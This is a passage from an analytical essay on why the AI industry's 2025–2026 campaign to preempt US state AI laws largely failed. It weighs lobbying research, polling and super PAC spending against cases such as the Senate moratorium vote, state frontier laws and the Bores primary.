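| Senate vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, later cut to five | Democrats, a few Republican senators, state officials, child-safety and AI safety groups | Low in the House, high in the Senate | Block | Industry got nothing; advocates kept the state laws |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | Preemption without comparable federal rules | The same coalition | High | Block | Industry got nothing; advocates kept the state laws |
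| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits, funding conditions and agency action against state laws | State officials, with fewer Republicans than before | High at the signing, lower afterwards | Limit its effects, with no vote to win | Courts suspended two state laws, neither of them about catastrophic risk |
| White House pressure on Republican states, early 2026 | An end to AI bills, especially on frontier developers | Bill sponsors, Utah's governor, some Republican legislators | Low | Enact | Bills died in Utah and Florida and shrank to chatbots in Tennessee and Nebraska |
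| Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act, 2026 | One national standard with few duties | Safety advocates, unions, state legislators, some industry groups | Moderate | Block preemption and enact federal rules | Neither side got a law |
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–2026 | Vetoes or weaker bills | Bill sponsors, safety groups, Anthropic in California | Moderate in the states, low nationally | Enact | Industry escaped release bans; advocates got disclosure duties in three states and audits in one |
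| Bores primary, June 2026 | The defeat of a RAISE Act sponsor | Public First and smaller super PACs | Very high | Elect one candidate | Bores lost to another supporter of AI rules |
| Other 2026 races | Friendly members in both parties | Public First, Guardrails Alliance, many Democratic candidates | Low in most primaries, high by November | Elect or defeat many candidates | Industry's candidates won most primaries but lost most contested November races; Public First's did little better |

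Eight cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations statistically, and each contest affected the next. Opponents who organised in May 2025 were ready when preemption returned in November, and the White House turned to an executive order and phone calls after Congress failed to act. An explanation is therefore most convincing when it accounts for a case that the others can't.

### Blocking is easier than enacting

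Much research on lobbying relies on memorable but atypical examples. To avoid this, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of issues for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They picked organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

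Baumgartner and colleagues found that 60 per cent of the campaigns they studied failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. Defending the existing policy was one of the best single predictors of success.

States could already write AI laws, so the industry needed Congress to change the policy. It failed in July 2025, in the defense bill, and again with the 2026 bills. In Utah the industry had the advantage of defending existing law, because the sponsor had to pass a new one and the House majority leader could stop the bill by postponing it.

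The three state frontier laws fit the study worst. Advocates had to get new laws passed, and they did so in all three states within ten months, although they gave up much of what they had first asked for. The study may not apply to state politics, since it sampled only federal issues. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, so there were fewer points where a bill could be blocked. The executive order is also a poor test, because Baumgartner and colleagues warn that their method may undercount issues fought only in agencies or courts.

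They also found that about 40 per cent of the advocates they identified were government officials, not outside lobbyists. The attorneys general who opposed preemption were advocates in this sense, and so were Cruz and Sacks on the other side. Comparing the two sides' money leaves out people who can sue, veto or hold up a bill without spending any.

### Public attention weakens business influence

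Voter attention may explain why the moratorium passed the House before it failed in the Senate, which the advantage of the status quo doesn't explain. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that business usually gets its way on subjects that voters ignore and loses influence once they start to watch.

Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. The rules have large effects on jobs and ownership, but the public seldom pays attention to them and parties and legislatures mostly stay uninvolved, so organised managers got to write them. He attributed the managers' influence to their lobbying skill and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

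The moratorium is the best fit. It passed the House by one vote when hardly anyone outside the committee had noticed it, and it failed after six weeks of letters, broadcasts and phone calls. The quieter cases fit too. Yager amended his Tennessee bill after a phone call that morning, and late amendments that few people outside Sacramento followed removed the audits from SB 53. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) concluded from newer research that this kind of low-attention lobbying had persisted in a noisier, more populist period.

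Two cases don't fit the pattern of the industry doing better when fewer people are paying attention. Trump could sign the executive order in front of cameras, while opponents were fully alert, because he didn't need anyone's vote. Illinois passed the strictest of the three frontier laws without much national attention, when the industry should have found it easiest to stop. The defense bill also shows that quiet tactics have a limit, since Republican leaders kept their text private but the people who had fought the moratorium were already watching.

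If Culpepper is right about donations, super PACs were a risky tool for the industry. An $8 million campaign against one candidate attracts public attention that lobbying can avoid, and Bores made the spending an issue in the race.

### What voters want and what they vote on

Whether attention hurts the industry depends partly on public opinion. Polls measure separately whether people want AI rules and whether AI affects how they vote.

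Public support for AI rules was high in both years. In a 2025 Gallup survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred speed. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 86 per cent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent would not.

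Most Republican voters also want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66 per cent of Americans wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. Support was 61 per cent among Republicans and 74 per cent among Democrats. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, in which most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took AI's risks seriously enough. In that poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 61 per cent of Republicans favoured stricter rules, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

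Polls also show support for restraint, though the level depends on the question. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 30 per cent of the Quinnipiac sample chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose slowing down. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, found that 64 per cent supported an immediate pause.

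Public opinion is less clearly divided on preemption itself. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* found 55 per cent of 763 voters against the 2025 moratorium, 18 per cent for it and 27 per cent unsure. That autumn, the institute's *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* found 57 per cent against adding preemption to the defense bill and 19 per cent for it. The institute opposed both measures. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* reported on a June 2025 poll that TechNet, which wanted preemption, helped run. Most Americans in that poll favoured a national AI standard and thought that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder for the country to compete with China.

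These results are compatible, because people can want a national standard and still object to blocking state laws before one exists. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters wanted AI developed carefully, but voters agreed little on who should regulate it. Public support for AI rules is therefore much firmer than support for having states write them.

AI's weight in voting is far smaller, and estimates of it vary with the wording of the question. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed almost 6,200 people in early 2026 and reported that they were willing to vote against candidates over AI. People can easily say this when asked only about AI. The next table shows polls that set AI beside other issues, with figures from Navigator Research, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026),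 and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, October | Top five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% | Inflation and cost of living, 61% |
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for your vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, 1–19 October | Extremely important to your vote for Congress | 30% (data centre construction) | Situation in Iran, 47% |
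| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote | 1% | AI came last |

The 35 per cent and 1 per cent figures are compatible because respondents could name many important issues, but few would pick AI as the one that decided their vote. AI was rising quickly as a priority, though, since only 7 per cent had put it among their top five in December 2025. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

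Cygnal, a Republican firm, also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on. According to Mills, its founder said that respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers. This evidence suggests that few politicians would lose a seat over AI alone, but hardly any would gain votes by defending the companies. Local ballot measures let people vote on data centres separately from other issues. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at Mills's webinar that he saw little difference between the parties in those votes.

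### What election money can buy

If so few people vote on AI, super PACs have to win votes with ads on other subjects, and most of their ads were about other subjects. Research suggests that this is very hard in a general election. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. Such experiments compare voters whom a campaign contacted with a similar group it left alone. In both the earlier and the new experiments, the average effect on whom people chose in general elections was zero.

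Campaigns persuaded some voters in two rare cases. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding people open to persuasion. In the second, campaigns contacted voters early and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it faded before election day. The nine new experiments tested personal contact, so there is less evidence on advertising, which is most of what super PACs buy.

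The finding does not extend to primaries. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* reported Kalla and Broockman's view that voters are more persuadable in primaries and ballot-measure fights, where they can rely less on party to decide. On this evidence, the two AI networks were right to put most of their money into primaries, whatever their reasons.

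Crypto money also did better in primaries than in general elections in 2026. By White's count, crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, or 64 per cent, backed winners. Fairshake then lost three of its four competitive general-election races. But it supported Republicans in all four, and Republicans did badly that November, so persuasion alone can't explain the gap. The primary wins don't prove that ads decided those races either, since super PACs choose candidates partly for their chances of winning.

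Money can also influence politicians who fear it, even if it doesn't persuade voters. Leading the Future hoped for this kind of effect when it attacked Bores. Kalla and Broockman say their results don't cover campaigns that change candidates' positions or news coverage. An average persuasive effect of zero in general elections would weaken the threat only if legislators knew about it and believed it.

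### The industry was divided

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the clearest case of an industry split that helped advocates, because legislators could point to a frontier developer willing to accept the bill. The 2026 federal bills are another case, since companies that wanted one national rule disagreed about whether to accept audits and fines in return.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress goes further, telling Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing role in AI legislation and that the fight might not have happened without that role. This could be true of the super PACs, where rivalry between companies raised the spending, but it can't be true of preemption as a whole. Thierer proposed his moratorium in May 2024, before Anthropic gave SB 1047 its tentative support, and most of the state officials who fought the ban had no ties to any AI company.

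The Senate vote is the hardest case for this explanation. Amodei opposed the moratorium in print, and some large firms may have been lukewarm about it, but most of the industry's lobbying supported it and it still failed. The Bores primary fits the explanation no better, since the industry split as sharply as it ever has and Bores, whom Leading the Future targeted, still lost.

Even a united industry might not have won. Mark A. Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position and found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side, according to the journal American Affairs. Issues that unite business are often prominent, and politicians have the most reason to follow voters on prominent issues. Preemption had become such an issue by July 2025.

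### The Republican party was divided

This explanation fits the Senate vote almost exactly. Democrats were united, so four Republican defectors were enough to defeat the ban, though the count was a face-saving 99–1. Axios reported that Trump's aides were split too, partly because some feared the ban would make it harder for states to protect children on social media. The same dispute helped keep preemption out of the defense bill.

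The split among Republicans explains less about the states than about Congress. Newsom and Hochul are Democrats, and they cut back their own party's bills, while Illinois Democrats passed a stronger one with Republican votes. In Utah, Republicans were openly divided over Fiefia's bill, and its supporters lost. The split defeated preemption because Congress needed nearly every Republican vote to pass it, whereas the White House could stop a state bill with the help of a single legislative leader.

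Public opinion also partly explains the divisions among Republicans. When three-fifths of a party's voters want more AI regulation, a senator who breaks with the leadership can find support among them. But legislators in Utah and Tennessee gave in even though their voters presumably held similar views.

### The industry asked for too much

After the defense bill failed, Transformer wrote that Scalise, Cruz and the industry groups behind them had "once again overplayed their hand". A narrower offer might have kept the musicians, parents and AI safety groups from ending up on the same side.

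The defense bill fits the pattern well, since the same demand had failed five months earlier. The state frontier laws fit it in reverse, because the companies mostly asked legislators and governors to remove particular provisions and got most of what they asked for.

The Senate vote doesn't fit the pattern as neatly. Cruz's final compromise was much weaker than the House ban, and it still failed, mainly over the wording of its exemptions. Alix Fraser of Issue One, a political reform group that opposed the ban, told Axios that the budget bill had been the best chance for "something this bad to get through". If that is right, Cruz's supporters had a reason to ask for a lot while they had the chance.

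The 2026 bills are a better test of whether preemption failed because its sponsors asked for too much, since this time they asked for less preemption and offered substantial regulation in return. The bills won six declared supporters across both parties, whereas the moratorium never had any among House Democrats, but they did not get a floor vote. The new terms also lost the sponsors the support of part of the industry. Asking for too much therefore explains why the first two attempts failed, but not why the third stalled.

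### Whether inaction suits the industry

A sceptic can question the assumption, common to all five explanations, that the industry lost something important when preemption failed. By December 2026 Congress had not passed a binding law on frontier developers. Developers needed no federal licence, faced no compulsory federal audit, and could decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. Rogelberg judged that a slow-moving Congress favours Leading the Future. On the sceptic's view, each round of argument over preemption delayed federal rules, which companies had more reason to fear than any law a state had passed.

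The status-quo research supports the sceptic. Frank Baumgartner explained the weak link between money and policy change by saying that if the wealthy really wanted something, "they probably already have it", as quoted in AlterNet's *In-Depth Study Shows that the Primary Effect of Lobbyists Is to Block*. Companies that want to build AI without federal limits already can, so their failure to change the law would be a poor measure of their influence.

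In 2026, industry groups preferred no federal law to the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with audits and fines. In early October, Trump announced that several leading developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. 商傳媒 reported that the agreements named no consequences for a company that broke them. Nick Penniman, the founder of Issue One, told Mills's webinar that some AI leaders were saying government could set rules, "but don't really".

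The July defeat also hurt preemption's supporters less than it might have, because even if the measure had passed, California and New York could have turned down the new broadband money and enacted their frontier AI laws anyway.

Several facts count against the sceptic. Andreessen Horowitz and its allies pursued preemption for more than a year, spending considerable money and hurting their reputations, which they had no reason to do if preemption was worth little to them. Some of the spending was meant to deter strict laws of any kind, but the defense bill campaign was only about preemption. The House's version of the moratorium would have stopped all three frontier laws. Instead, developers must now give those states reports and incident notices, and Illinois will also require an outside audit from 2028.

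Nor did the lack of a federal statute leave companies alone, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department made it withdraw Fable 5.

Supporters of preemption also have to concede more to get it, as Transformer predicted. The concessions grew from almost nothing in July 2025 to audits and incident reports a year later. A company that expects a federal law eventually would have done better to agree to a deal early.

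How much the defeats hurt a company therefore depends on what it wanted. Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted states out of model development, lost a good deal. A frontier developer that already published its safety plans, and mainly feared a rule that could stop a release, lost much less. No such rule has become law, and until one does, the developer can keep training larger models. For safety advocates who expect dangerous systems within a few years, that delay is a loss.
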